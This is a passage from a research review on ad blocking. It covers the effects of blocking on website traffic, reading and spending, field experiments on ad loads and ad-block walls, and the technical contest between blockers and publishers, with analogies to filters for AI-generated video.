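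The study had no data on income, so these are calculations that assume each visit with ads earns as much as before. Gordon and colleagues note that if blocking shrinks the supply of advertising space, the price of reaching customers must rise, which would reduce the loss. Showing more ads to visitors who don't block them would also reduce it, at least until those visitors got tired of the ads.

Large sites are also partly protected because their staff sell some ad space directly to advertisers, under contracts that promise a certain number of views. An industry source told the researchers that this space earns about five times as much per view as space sold through automated exchanges. A site with 100 page views might sell 20 directly at 5 each and the other 80 through an exchange at 1 each, for a total of 180. If visitors block ads on 20 of the views, the site can still deliver the 20 it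 promised and loses only exchange views. It earns 160, a drop of 11%, while a site with no direct sales loses 20%.

If visitors block 80 of the 100 views, the site loses 1 per blocked view and still earns 100. Each further blocked view costs it 5. A large site may therefore barely notice blocking for years and then lose income quickly.

The data are consistent with this. Among the fifth of sites with the best starting ranks, the effect of blocking on rank was indistinguishable from zero. Among the rest, γ was 0.79, higher than the whole-sample average. But the study had no data on which sites sold ads directly, and large sites differ in other ways that could protect them, such as having a name people remember.

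If 20% of viewers hide a maker's AI videos, the maker loses 20% of the views. A website that loses 20% of its ad views spends less on articles and then loses some of the other 80% as well. A channel that spends almost nothing on each clip has little to cut, so its loss probably stays near 20%. Someone who spends a lot on a film with AI-made scenes could, like a website, also lose viewers after cutting spending.

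### Readers who block read more

Yan, Miller and Skiera studied individual readers instead of sites in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?* They used a European newspaper's records of 3.1 million visits by 79,856 registered readers between June and September 2015. They don't name the newspaper but compare it to the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. Everything on its site was free at the time. About 24% of these readers used an ad blocker.

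The records show ad blocking only from the tenth of the 16 weeks. The researchers counted readers as new adopters if they had visited for two weeks with no blocked ads and then started blocking. They compared the change in reading among these 6,366 adopters with the change among 38,270 readers who never blocked, so a person who had always read a lot didn't count as evidence that blocking increases reading.

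People who adopted ad blockers read 21.0% to 43.2% more articles, across 13.4% to 29.1% more subject categories. They came back more often but didn't open more pages per visit, and they tended to go straight to the site instead of following a link from elsewhere. The effects were stronger among people with less experience of the site. Yan and colleagues had expected more pages per visit if blocking mainly freed people's attention, and more return visits if it helped them learn that they liked the newspaper. The results fit the second explanation better.

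People choose when to install a blocker, which could bias the comparison. Someone who gets interested in an election might spend more time online, get annoyed by ads and install a blocker in the same week, and the extra reading would be wrongly attributed to the blocker. Yan and colleagues tried to address this in two ways. They compared 1,124 people who adopted in week 12 with 1,167 who adopted in week 14, since both groups chose to install blockers. They also compared 2,882 readers who stopped blocking with 6,173 who continued. Neither the newspaper nor its competitors forced anyone to turn off a blocker in those months, so the people who stopped did so for their own reasons. These checks make the result more credible, but they don't explain why people adopted in one week and not another.

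The result doesn't conflict with the site data, because the study could not have detected a loss of investment. Its adopters had used ad blockers for at most five weeks, which is too short for a newspaper to change its budget. More importantly, adopters and other readers saw the same newspaper, so any harm blocking did to the journalism would have affected both groups and cancelled out in the comparison. The study measures the effect of removing ads while the articles stay the same. The early rise in traffic in the site data looks like the same effect.

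A small hypothetical site shows how both findings can hold. It has 1,000 readers, who each read 10 articles a month. Then 240 of them install ad blockers and start reading 13, so the total rises from 10,000 to 10,720. By the estimate in the site data, 24% blocking eventually cuts traffic by about 16%, to roughly 8,400 articles. If the drop is spread evenly, everyone reads about 22% less than they did just after the blockers were installed. Readers with blockers then read 10.2 articles each, which is 30% more than the 7.8 other readers average and slightly more than they read before installing blockers, even though the site has lost about a sixth of its traffic.

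The example also suggests that the damage to a site's appeal may be larger than the 16% fall in traffic, because extra visits from people who now enjoy the site more offset some of the lost visits. Readers who never installed a blocker lose the most, since they still see the ads and get the poorer site.

The extra reading may also come partly at the expense of other sites. If people who visit one newspaper more often visit others less, publishers as a group gain little. Even the newspaper that gets the extra visits earns no ad money from them. Yan and colleagues suggest that publishers consider other sources of income that respect people's wish to avoid ads.

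Platforms that offer AI filters are in a better position than sites whose readers block ads, since they can still sell ads beside whatever replaces a hidden video. If people come back more often because the platform hides videos they dislike, it earns more from them. It is unclear how much more, because an ad interrupts the article a person came to read, while an AI video in a feed is easy to scroll past.

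### What people with blockers buy

Blocking also affects advertisers, whose losses may give them a reason to make better ads. Todri (2021), *The Impact of Ad-blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, used a panel of 92,529 Americans who had bought something online at least once between 2015 and 2018. In return for free software, they let a research company record their browsing and purchases. About 10% of them installed a blocker during those years. Todri compared how their spending changed after installation with the change among people who didn't install one in the same weeks.

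Online spending by people with ad blockers fell by 1.45%. The drop was concentrated in brands that advertise heavily online, and for light advertisers it was too small to distinguish from zero. Spending on brands a person had never bought before fell by about 5%, while spending on familiar brands rose by about 3.4%. People with blockers also started 5.6% fewer sessions on search engines and made 5.5% fewer visits to online shops. This suggests that ads prompt many people to look for things they wouldn't look for on their own.

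To check whether something else led people both to install blockers and to spend less, Todri used the share of other panel members in the same zip code who had blockers, reasoning that people hear about the software from their neighbors. The result held, but the measure must be noisy because the average zip code had only about six panel members.

Todri also estimates that blocking reduces online spending by $14.2 billion a year. This figure deserves less trust than the others because it applies the result for American shoppers to 615 million users of blockers worldwide, at about $23 each. The 1.45% estimate also needs some caution. Panel members bought nothing in at least four weeks out of five, so the calculation adds one dollar to all spending before taking logarithms, and the percentage can depend on that choice.

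Todri's results suggest that some people who install ad blockers had been responding to ads, and that new brands lose the most when these people stop seeing them. Many advertisers believed that such people ignored ads anyway, in which case blocking would cost advertisers nothing and might even save them money, as in the model by Li and colleagues. Todri's finding probably has little relevance to AI filters, which don't block ads.

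### Which incentive the data support

The site and reader data support the claim that blocking reduces investment. Sites with more blocking lost traffic and published fewer words, and the reader study gives no reason to think that blocking itself put people off. However, none of these studies measured sites' income or their spending on writers, so the data don't directly show that blocking reduced either one.

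The data don't test the other claim, that blocking pushes publishers to make ads less annoying. Testing it would require comparing ads on sites with a lot of blocking and sites with little, and recording whether the ads covered the text, played sound or followed the reader down the page. Shiller and colleagues counted the ads on archived pages, but a count doesn't measure how annoying the ads are. Gordon and colleagues list the effect of blocking on the placement and price of ads among the questions for future research.

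A single publisher can probably do little to win back readers who block ads. Ken Fisher, the founder of the technology site Ars Technica, said that most people who blocked ads on his site did so because other sites had irritated them. He compared his many ad-blocking readers to restaurant customers who eat without paying. A site that removes its worst ads is in much the same position as a single advertiser that pays for a better ad, because it gives up income and wins back few readers unless many other sites do the same. Some people may keep blocking ads even if the ads improve. In the survey that Tobitt describes, 23% of people who blocked ads said they preferred not to see any, while 6% said they wanted to get rid of the most annoying ones.

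The claim about lost investment also has limits, because lower income doesn't always lead to less or worse content. Shiller and colleagues note that the music industry's income collapsed after file sharing, but the number and apparent quality of new recordings didn't fall, because making and releasing music had become cheaper. They see the same pattern in films and books. Ad-supported websites between 2013 and 2016 apparently had no such savings, or not enough.

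Makers of AI clips are more like the musicians than the websites, because AI has cut their costs so much. Costs have fallen less for people who film their own videos, so the evidence from websites suggests that they would put some of any income that filters restored into their work.

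## Experiments with ad blocking

People decide when to install a blocker, which weakens every comparison in the site and reader data. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose at random who sees ads. Most of these experiments measure how much users mind ads and how easily they change their habits. Both matter for the claim that blocking pushes producers to improve, since a producer has little reason to change anything for users who will stay regardless.

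### Paying people to switch

Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024) paid Americans with ad blockers to remove them for four weeks and Americans without blockers to install one. Their paper, *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, is a preliminary draft. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in research, and used a script to check who had a blocker. In total, 447 people with blockers and 356 without completed the first survey.

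Each person named the lowest payment they would accept to make the switch on all their personal devices. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that a computer would draw a random offer, and that anyone whose price was below the offer would be paid the full offer. Someone who would switch for $12 but asks for $18 is therefore never paid more than if they had asked for $12, and misses out whenever the offer falls between the two.

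The median price was $20 in both groups. Some people in each group wanted more than $100, and the highest answers, $50,000 from someone with a blocker and $1 million from someone without, amount to refusals. Prices under $20.30 came from 50% of people with blockers and about 62% of people without. These figures suggest that closer to half would switch for under $20, although Lin and colleagues write that most would.

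People wanted $20 to install a free ad blocker. Some may like ads, but much of the price probably reflects the bother of installing it, distrust of unfamiliar software, and worry that websites will stop working. Several people without blockers dropped out when asked to install one, even though the payment was higher than the price they had named.

The researchers took the 445 people whose price for switching was under $20.30 and offered a random half of them that sum to switch. The others carried on as before. In all, 370 people finished the experiment. Those who gave up their blockers became less satisfied with browsing and with their recent purchases, each by just over a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Those who installed one reported fewer regretted purchases and fewer negative feelings, by similar amounts.

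These effects are fragile because the sample is small, the researchers tested many outcomes, and the two results for people who gave up blockers are significant only at the 10% level. The draft reports that people who tried a blocker came to think less well of advertising, but the researchers' conference slides, *The Welfare Effects of Advertising Exposure*, report that these people's opinions hardly changed and that people who gave up their blockers became more aware of the benefits of ads.

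### Habit and default settings

Two weeks after the experiment ended, many participants who had removed their ad blocker hadn't put it back, and many who had installed one still had it. The effect was larger among the new blocker users, so trying a blocker seems to have won over more people than trying ads did. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to a mixture of experience and inertia. Inertia alone would explain why people in both groups kept their new setup, but not why the effect was larger among the new blocker users.

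The difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks. Only 65 of the 108 people asked to install a blocker took the final survey, compared with 96 of the 113 in their comparison group. The missing people probably include many who disliked the blocker. The same thing happened to a lesser extent among people asked to remove one.

The units may also exaggerate the difference. The draft's estimates are 2.56 for installing a blocker and 0.97 for removing one, apparently in standard deviations of each comparison group. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the comparison group without blockers had installed one, a standard deviation would be 22 percentage points, and the effect of installing would be about 56 points. If 20% of the comparison group with blockers had removed theirs, a standard deviation would be 40 points, and the effect of removing would be about 39 points. The effect of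 installing would then be 1.4 times as large as the effect of removing, not 2.6 times.

Even so, the experiment suggests that about half of people would accept either seeing ads or blocking them, and would mostly keep whichever they have now. The share of people who block ads may therefore reflect how hard blocking is to set up as much as how many people dislike ads. This fits the history of ad blocking, much of which spread through browsers and other products with blocking built in. But Lin and colleagues paid people to switch and didn't change a default setting, and people who answer surveys for small sums may switch for less money than others would.

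An AI content filter is usually easier to turn on than an ad blocker is to install, but users still have to find the setting. If people are as indifferent to AI videos as half of this sample were to ads, a filter will have many users if it is on by default and few if it is off. Publishers couldn't choose the default for ad blockers because outsiders wrote them. A platform that supplies its own AI filter can choose the default, so it partly decides how much income the makers of AI videos lose.

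### Hiding ads on Facebook

In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) measured how much ads reduce people's use of a platform. They recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in the second half of 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. After six weeks, the extension started hiding ads from 413 of them, while 414 others saw Facebook as usual. The remaining 983 took part in a separate test of ad targeting.

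Ads initially made up about 13% of what people saw. The extension cut this by 82%, to under 2%. Over the next six weeks, people saw 9% more posts and comments and spent 6% more time on Facebook, about 40 extra seconds a day. The gain in time is too small to distinguish from zero in the main analysis, though it is clearer in versions that reduce the influence of a few very heavy users. The effect hadn't grown after 19 weeks.

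This is an elasticity of −0.07, meaning that a 1% rise in the ad load cuts time spent by 0.07%. Handling the heavy users differently gives −0.16. If Facebook showed everyone 10% more ads, people would spend 0.7% less time there at an elasticity of −0.07, and Facebook would still show about 9% more ads in total. This is the trade-off in Anderson and Gans's model. With sensitivity this low, advertisers' falling willingness to pay for each extra ad is likely to limit the ad load well before users' impatience does. But the estimate comes from removing nearly all ads, and people might react more strongly if the number doubled.

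A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. For years, a random 0.5% of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook. Either the ads bother people little, or benefits such as discovering products offset the annoyance.

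Because users respond only weakly to the number of ads, the threat of their leaving puts little pressure on platforms to improve. A platform that halved its ads would lose nearly half its ad income and gain only a few percent more of users' time. Blocking is a stronger threat, but a single site can do little to win back people who block. The experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that many people keep a blocker once they have tried one.

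Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited their Facebook sample through Facebook ads, so nobody in it blocked ads there. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how the most irritated people feel, but a good guide to how people who still see ads feel, and a platform only has to consider those people when it sets its ad load. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, and much Facebook use happens on phones. The nine-year experiment covered both desktop computers and phones.

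In the targeting test, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for a person with ads chosen for other people. Time on the platform barely changed in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it fell by 13%, a larger effect than the gain from removing most ads. However, the fall isn't statistically significant in the main analysis when the researchers use a stricter method for repeated measurements of the same person. Still, the result suggests that platforms have a reason to match ads better but not to show fewer.

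Facebook also seems to adjust ad load for each user. Two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users, and users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads had ad loads nearly two percentage points lower. This is some evidence that a recommendation feed can show people less of what they dislike without waiting for them to install a filter.

Control over ads may matter as well. *From Detractors to Enhancers* (Adam, Kosin and Benlian, 2025) found that visitors who could customize the ads on a media website spent 13.7% more time there than visitors to a version with no ads. Perhaps customizing the ads was engaging in itself, in which case the gain might fade.

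The Facebook results suggest a problem for filtering AI content. People complain about ads but scroll past them, so their dislike barely affects how long they spend on a platform. If they scroll past AI slop just as easily, a platform that judges its feed by time spent would have little reason to remove it, even if most users said they disliked it.

### Refusing readers who block

Publishers can respond to ad blockers by improving their ads or by putting up an ad-block wall, a notice that refuses access until the visitor turns the blocker off. Zhao, Kalra and colleagues (2020), in *To be Tough or Soft*, tested a wall on the website of the business magazine Forbes, where Kalra worked. They randomly split 40,000 visitors with ad blockers into two equal groups. From August 13, 2018, both groups saw "acceptable" ads, the less intrusive kind that some blockers let through. From September 13 until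 the trial ended on October 22, one group saw a wall instead and had to whitelist the page or the whole site to read anything.

Compared with acceptable ads, the wall reduced page views per visit by 19.3%, actions such as scrolling or playing a video by 36.6%, and time spent by 23.0%. Zhao and colleagues also sorted readers into three groups by how much they had used the site before the wall went up. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

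| Earlier use of the site | Share of readers | Share of visits | Page views | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85.8% | 55.8% | −22.7% | −15.0% | −3.3% |
| Medium | 12.9% | 33.0% | −10.8% | −20.2% | −10.8% |
| High | 1.4% | 11.3% | −2.0% | −2.1% | −7.6% |

Casual readers left in the largest numbers, which makes sense if they had come for one article they could do without. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the wall didn't affect the most engaged readers, because none of the changes in that group is statistically significant. But the group has only about 540 people, and the margin of error on its page views runs from a fall of about 30% to a rise of almost 40%, so the trial can't rule out serious losses among loyal readers.

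The figures for actions and time also need caution, because the fall in each of the three groups is smaller than the fall for everyone together. That shouldn't happen if the groups include everyone. The page-view figures are more consistent.

Readers whitelisted the site on 48.3% of visits in the first 20 days of the wall and on 65.5% in the next 20. The rate rose mainly because people who refused stopped coming, rather than because the wall gradually persuaded them. Visits per reader fell from 1.96 to 1.33 over the same periods, so visits with whitelisting fell slightly, from about 0.95 per reader to 0.87. Some of the people who seemed to stop coming may only have deleted the cookies that the researchers used to recognize them.

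*To be Tough or Soft* describes the harm from the wall as easing over time. *A field study on the impact of the counter ad-blocking wall strategy* (2025), a later journal article on a trial of the same two strategies, describes the harm as still growing, though more slowly. In that analysis, the wall put off people who read for entertainment more than people who read for practical purposes, and it hurt popular and new articles more than niche and old ones.

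Neither publication reports income, so neither shows whether a wall pays. Every page view behind the wall carries ordinary ads, which are usually worth more than acceptable ones. With 19.3% fewer page views, the wall earns more if ordinary ads bring in at least 24% more per page than acceptable ads do after any fee. The whitelisting rates suggest that page views may really have fallen by about 30%, in which case ordinary ads would have to bring in around 45% more. Readers who met the wall also waited 20.5% longer before their next visit. Zhao and colleagues advise against a wall unless a publisher has many loyal readers, and suggest not showing it to newcomers until they know the site. That advice seems sensible for a site that wants to grow, but a publisher short of cash could reasonably choose differently.

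A wall that shuts out visitors who use ad blockers works only because they want what is behind it. Someone who posts AI clips to a feed can't use one, since people who filter the clips haven't asked to see them. A platform could refuse service to people who filter, but it loses too little from filtering to have much reason to do so.

### Shopping with and without ads

Advertisers often say that ads help people find better and cheaper products faster, so blocking them would hurt shoppers. Frik, Haviland and Acquisti tested this in *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior*, a laboratory study of 212 people who searched for and chose products with real money at stake. Some participants saw contextual ads, which match a search query or the content of a page, while others had them blocked. Blocking made no statistically significant difference to the prices of the products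 people chose, the time they spent searching, or their satisfaction with the result.

This result may not contradict Todri's finding that shoppers spent slightly less online after installing a blocker, because an experiment with 212 people has little chance of detecting an effect that small. Participants in the laboratory had also been told to shop, so ads could only help or hinder a search already under way, whereas Todri's shoppers could choose not to shop at all. Ads may have little effect on people who know what they want but still prompt unplanned purchases. Lin and colleagues found no significant effect on spending either, but their sample was also small.

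A larger experiment is under way. *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026) describes a registered plan to compare 1,200 Americans over three months of ordinary browsing. A third have an ad blocker, a third have an extension that prevents ads based on their past browsing, and a third see the usual personalized ads. The researchers will count the searches, sites and hours between someone's first search for a product and the purchase. With 400 people in each group, the experiment can reliably detect a change in the share of shopping sessions that end in a purchase only if the change is about 40% or more.

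### Producers who never have to respond

These experiments change what users see without affecting producers. The Facebook extension hid ads only after Facebook had sent them, and Facebook went on sending the same share of ads to people who saw almost none. At Forbes, readers who met the wall and readers who saw acceptable ads could choose from the same articles. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that advertising is a fairly efficient way to pay for social media, but they state that this assumes the quality of the content stays constant. The site data from Shiller and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

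More time wouldn't solve the problem. The Facebook experiment without feed ads ran for nine years, long enough for a company to change its spending. But a company has no reason to rebuild its product over the ad income from 0.5% of its users, and those users saw posts from the same people as everyone else. *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking* (Acquisti and Cheyre, 2025) describes the platform designed for the newer trial. Acquisti and Cheyre plan to use it to study how people with blockers respond to sites that shut them out, and how ads affect the quality of the content people read. The platform has the same limit as the Facebook experiment, because it can show whether a person with a blocker moves to better or worse sites, but not whether the sites themselves get worse.

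Measuring lost investment directly would require randomly assigning different levels of ad blocking to whole websites, then waiting years while their owners hired or fired writers. Few publishers would agree to that. A video platform could run a similar experiment with AI content because it controls both the feed and the filter. It could hide AI videos by default on randomly chosen topics and count uploads on those topics over the following year. Some makers would probably move to the other topics, so a simple comparison with the unfiltered topics would overstate how much the filter reduced AI videos overall.

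## The technical contest between blockers and publishers

Forbes could show its wall to people with ad blockers only because its pages could detect the software. Publishers have used such detection since at least 2011, when EasyList's volunteers began writing rules against it. The contest was at first about addresses and names in a page's code. It later came to involve how ads look, who serves them and who makes the browser. These later issues matter more for AI content, which filters can't identify by an ad server's address.

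### Scripts that detect blockers

A detection script usually relies on bait. The page contains an empty element with a name such as "banner_ads", which a filter list is almost certain to match, and the script measures the element's height. A height of zero indicates that a blocker has hidden the element. The site can then ask the visitor to turn the blocker off, refuse access, show a different ad, or record the visit.

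In March 2016 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade body, gave its members a script for detecting ad blockers. *Block the blocker* (Gupta and Panda, 2020) lists the IAB's recommended steps as detect, explain, ask and limit. *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (Nithyanand, Khattak et al., 2016) reports the first systematic count of sites using detection scripts. The researchers collected more than 200,000 scripts from the 5,000 most visited websites, grouped those whose code used similar words, and inspected the groups by hand. At least 335 sites, or 6.7%, ran detection scripts, which came from 12 suppliers, most of them advertising companies. News sites made up 19.5% of the 335 but only 9.4% of all 5,000. The true share of sites running detection scripts was probably higher, because the method missed disguised code and any script shared by five or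 fewer sites.

People who maintain filter lists can respond by blocking the detection script or by letting the bait load, so that the script finds nothing missing. EasyList, for example, blocked files called "ads.js" on every site. The French site Numerama used a file with that name as bait, so EasyList's maintainers added an exception for Numerama. By the 2016 count, at least one of three popular extensions could already stop half of the detection scripts.

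*The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) tried to trace the growth of ad-blocker detection by running old versions of two filter lists against Internet Archive copies of the top 5,000 sites. The number of sites matching one list, Anti-Adblock Killer, rose from zero in April 2014 to 331 in July 2016. Some of that rise reflects the growth of the list, which had 353 rules when it started in 2014 and 1,811 by the end. A site that had run a detection script for years would count as new on the day a volunteer wrote a rule for it.

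In *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues looked for anti-adblockers without using lists. They loaded each of the top 10,000 sites with and without a blocker and compared which parts of its scripts ran. A script that takes a different path when a blocker is present is reacting to the blocker somehow. They found such scripts on 30.5% of the sites, and Marketing Dive gives their figure for the top 1,000 as 38%.

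Most of these sites did not visibly react to ad blockers. Zhu and colleagues checked 1,000 of them by hand and saw no reaction on 934. If the rest of the sample was similar, about 2% of the top 10,000 sites reacted visibly. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild* (Mughees, Qian and Shafiq) found 686 sites in the top 100,000, or 0.7%, that did so on their homepages.

The 30.5% figure probably overstates how many publishers set out to detect blockers. The most common sources of the scripts were Google Analytics, Google's DoubleClick advertising service and YouTube, which site owners add for other reasons. Some publishers did check for blockers deliberately. Business Insider's own script recorded in the visitor's browser whether a blocker was running, without showing a message.

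The count also depends on the blocker. Garimella and colleagues found requests for known detection scripts on 10.8% of 30,000 news articles with no blocker and on 33% with AdBlock or Adblock Plus. With uBlock the share was 8%, perhaps because uBlock cancelled many of the requests.

A later count in *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers* (Drazner, Jonker and colleagues, 2019) was 13.3% of the top 5,000 sites. This is higher than a single-day count would be because it includes any site that matched any version of a list on any day over several months.

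| Researchers | Sites | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nithyanand and colleagues | Top 5,000 | 2016 | Detection scripts that more than five sites shared | 6.7% |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Top 5,000 | July 2016 | Matches with one filter list | 8.7% |
| Mughees and colleagues | Top 100,000 | February 2017 | Visible reactions on the homepage | 0.7% |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Top 100,000 | April 2017 | Matches with one filter list | 5.0% |
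| Drazner and colleagues | Top 5,000 | April to August 2017 | Matches with any version of a list | 13.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Top 10,000 | Presented in 2018 | Scripts that ran differently with a blocker | 30.5% |

Most of the difference between the table's 6.7% and 30.5%, recorded two years apart, comes from what the researchers counted. Detection did spread between 2014 and 2017, but it is unclear by how much, and none of these counts covers the period after 2018. The low share of visible reactions fits the Forbes trial, in which the site lost many page views because of a wall. Publishers can count the visitors who block ads without putting up a wall and losing them.

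### How quickly each side responded

Iqbal and colleagues also measured how long volunteers took to write a rule after a site added a detection script. EasyList and a sister list that removes warnings together covered 82% of the scripts within 100 days, while Anti-Adblock Killer covered 32%. In many cases, a general rule against a script's supplier existed before the site began using the script.

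The faster list matched only 16 of the top 5,000 sites in July 2016, while Anti-Adblock Killer matched 331, so the faster list's 82% is probably based on few cases. The gap exists partly because EasyList's policy is to challenge detection only when it limits what a site can do or seriously disrupts browsing, and most detection is silent.

Drazner and colleagues measured how long a rule lasts before a site changes enough to escape it. They saved copies of the top 5,000 sites every day for 120 days in 2017 and checked whether each EasyList rule still matched something. The share of rules still working fell by about 0.13 percentage points a day, or roughly 10% over 75 days, and then levelled off. This is slow for something people often call an arms race. Some of the decline may not be a response to blocking, since sites change their code for many reasons. Rules against detection scripts showed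 no clear decline, but the data on them became too thin after about 45 days to say much.

Relying on volunteers to maintain the rules was a bigger weakness than the rules themselves. Anti-Adblock Killer received no updates after November 2016, and a successor called Nano Defender took over its rules. Iqbal and colleagues proposed a classifier that would find detection scripts automatically. It caught 99.7% of known examples and wrongly flagged 3.2% of other scripts. That error rate is a problem when detection scripts are rare. For example, if one script in 1,000 detects blockers, the classifier would find nearly all of the 100 detection scripts among 100,000 and wrongly flag about 3,200 others. It can save volunteers time, but someone still has to check its results. The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI content wherever most posts are human-made.

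### Ads that the host serves itself

Most blocking rules name the address of an outside advertising company, so they don't block ads served from the publisher's own address. Some companies get around the rules by having the publisher create an address under its own name that points to the outside company's server. The browser then seems to be contacting the publisher. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, reports that uBlock Origin began unmasking such addresses in Firefox in 2019.

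Two studies from 2026 show how well filter lists work when requests no longer go to an outside address. Both concern trackers, the code that records what visitors do, so they are only indirect evidence about ads. In *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), EasyList and its companion list against trackers, EasyPrivacy, caught none of the requests that carried tracking data to a site's own address. The researchers then wrote 181 new rules based on combinations of terms that recurred in these requests. The rules caught 63% of the tracking requests, but also 3% of other requests, which could break pages.

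*SST-Guard* (2026), by contrast, reports that EasyPrivacy blocked 93.5% of Google Analytics requests in a setup where the data goes first to the site's own server. A few rules matched Google's standard names for the path and its parameters, which most of the sites had kept. The rules failed where sites had customised those names, and the list blocked nothing on 166 domains.

Serving content from a publisher's own address therefore protects it only if it also looks different from what other sites serve. Making it different takes work, and software that thousands of sites use at its default settings is easy to recognise. Drazner and colleagues found 20 sites running versions of BlockAdblock, a popular script for detecting ad blockers, and recognised it even on the ten sites that served their own copies.

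Facebook's ads are harder to block because the company serves them itself and has engineers to disguise them. In 2016 it renamed the page elements around its ads, and filter-list maintainers soon updated their rules. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) describes how blockers then looked for the word "Sponsored", which advertising rules require Facebook to show. Facebook kept changing the code behind the word without changing how it looked. It also planted decoys in ordinary posts, so that a careless rule would hide friends' posts.

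Even so, the extension in the Facebook experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed most ads. Facebook had little reason to fight an extension that so few people used, but the result suggests that a host's own ads can be blocked, though with more difficulty. A huge host also attracts a lot of effort from blockers, because one working rule benefits everyone who uses the site.

Hosts can disguise ads more effectively in video. A player normally fetches the ad and the video separately, so a blocker can cancel the request for the ad. If the host joins the two on its own server, the browser receives one continuous stream and the blocker has no separate request to cancel. But the player still needs the ad's timing to show a countdown or a link to the advertiser, and a blocker might use the same information.

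### YouTube against ad blockers

YouTube serves its own ads. It also tells viewers on its help page that blocking ads breaks its terms and that it may stop playback for people who continue, according to Adblock (2026), a Swedish website about ad blocking. Viewers can allow ads, pay for one of two subscriptions, or keep the blocker and expect videos to stop. The cheaper subscription, Premium Lite, cost 99 kronor a month in Sweden in November 2026.

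A wall makes more sense for YouTube than it did for Forbes. Casual Forbes readers could probably find similar articles elsewhere, but many YouTube videos aren't available anywhere else. YouTube also pays to stream videos to people who block its ads, so it loses little when they leave. It can also sell subscriptions to people who dislike ads. TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers* doesn't show how many subscribed because their ad blocker stopped working.

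People who neither block ads nor pay to avoid them may be seeing more ads. *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge. Are you affected?* (Siddiqui, 2026) collects complaints of three ads in a row instead of two, and of interruptions every three or four minutes. Anderson and Gans's model predicts something like this when ad-averse users start to block. But forum complaints can't establish that YouTube raised its ad load for everyone, or why it might have, and some came from people who paid for Premium Lite.

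YouTube has not managed to stop ad blocking. In July 2026 DuckDuckGo, known for its privacy-focused search engine, announced that its browser would block YouTube ads by default on iPhones, Windows and Macs. Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026) reports that the browser removes ads before and during videos and uses uBlock Origin's filter lists. This suggests that in mid-2026 YouTube was still sending many ads in a form that software could separate from the video.

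### Blockers that judge how an ad looks

If publishers can change addresses and code, a blocker might do better to look at the page as a person does, because publishers can't easily change what people see without confusing them or breaking disclosure rules. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) describes a blocker that searched for visible signs such as AdChoices, a small logo that the advertising industry puts on many ads. It found 208 of 212 ads with the logo and wrongly flagged 3 of 241 cases without one.

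Other developers trained neural networks to recognise the ads themselves. Adblock Plus's Sentinel project located ads in screenshots of Facebook, and another project, Percival, put an image classifier inside the browser.

Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven visual detectors they tested, including the logo search and networks modelled on Sentinel. They used adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Some made an ad pass as ordinary content. Others made harmless content look like an ad, which a site could use as bait to detect the blocker. One pattern worked on nearly all combinations of websites and ads, so an ad network wouldn't need to make a new one for each page.

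The researchers argue that the contest favors the publisher. Anyone can download the blocker and study its classifier for as long as they like before releasing an ad, while the blocker has to judge each page almost instantly on the user's own computer. Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2018, which weakens the evidence from those seven classifiers. The argument about time and access still holds, though, as long as classifiers make some mistakes that an attacker can find in advance.

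Visual blocking can also harm bystanders. In one of the attacks, a Facebook user posts a subtly altered image that makes the blocker hide another person's post beside it. A filter that judges whether pictures look AI-generated could make similar mistakes, and someone might trigger them to hide a rival's work.

Ads are easier to detect in one respect, because most are supposed to be recognisable. The maker of an AI video may want it to pass as real footage, so there may be no visible sign to search for. On the other hand, a platform can run its detector on its own servers, so makers can't download it and have to test it by posting. That is slower and gives the platform a chance to notice them.

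### What Manifest V3 took away

Chrome's old extension framework let an ad blocker examine each request as the browser made it and decide whether to cancel it. Under the replacement, Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Chrome can also suspend an extension's idle background program, which blocker makers feared would let ads through. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, reports limits of 30,000 rules per extension, with some flexibility, and 330,000 across all of a user's extensions.

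EasyList alone had more than 60,000 rules in 2019, but a blocker could drop many of them to meet the 30,000-rule limit, because most of the list's request-blocking rules did nothing useful in the test by Snyder and colleagues. The loss of flexibility may matter more, because a fixed list can't handle situations that nobody foresaw when it was written.

Google announced the change in 2018 and defended it on grounds of security, privacy and speed. An extension that can read every request can also steal passwords, and some extensions had turned malicious. Critics pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Security and advertising revenue could both have motivated the change, but Google's internal reasons aren't public. Google raised some of the limits after makers of ad blockers complained.

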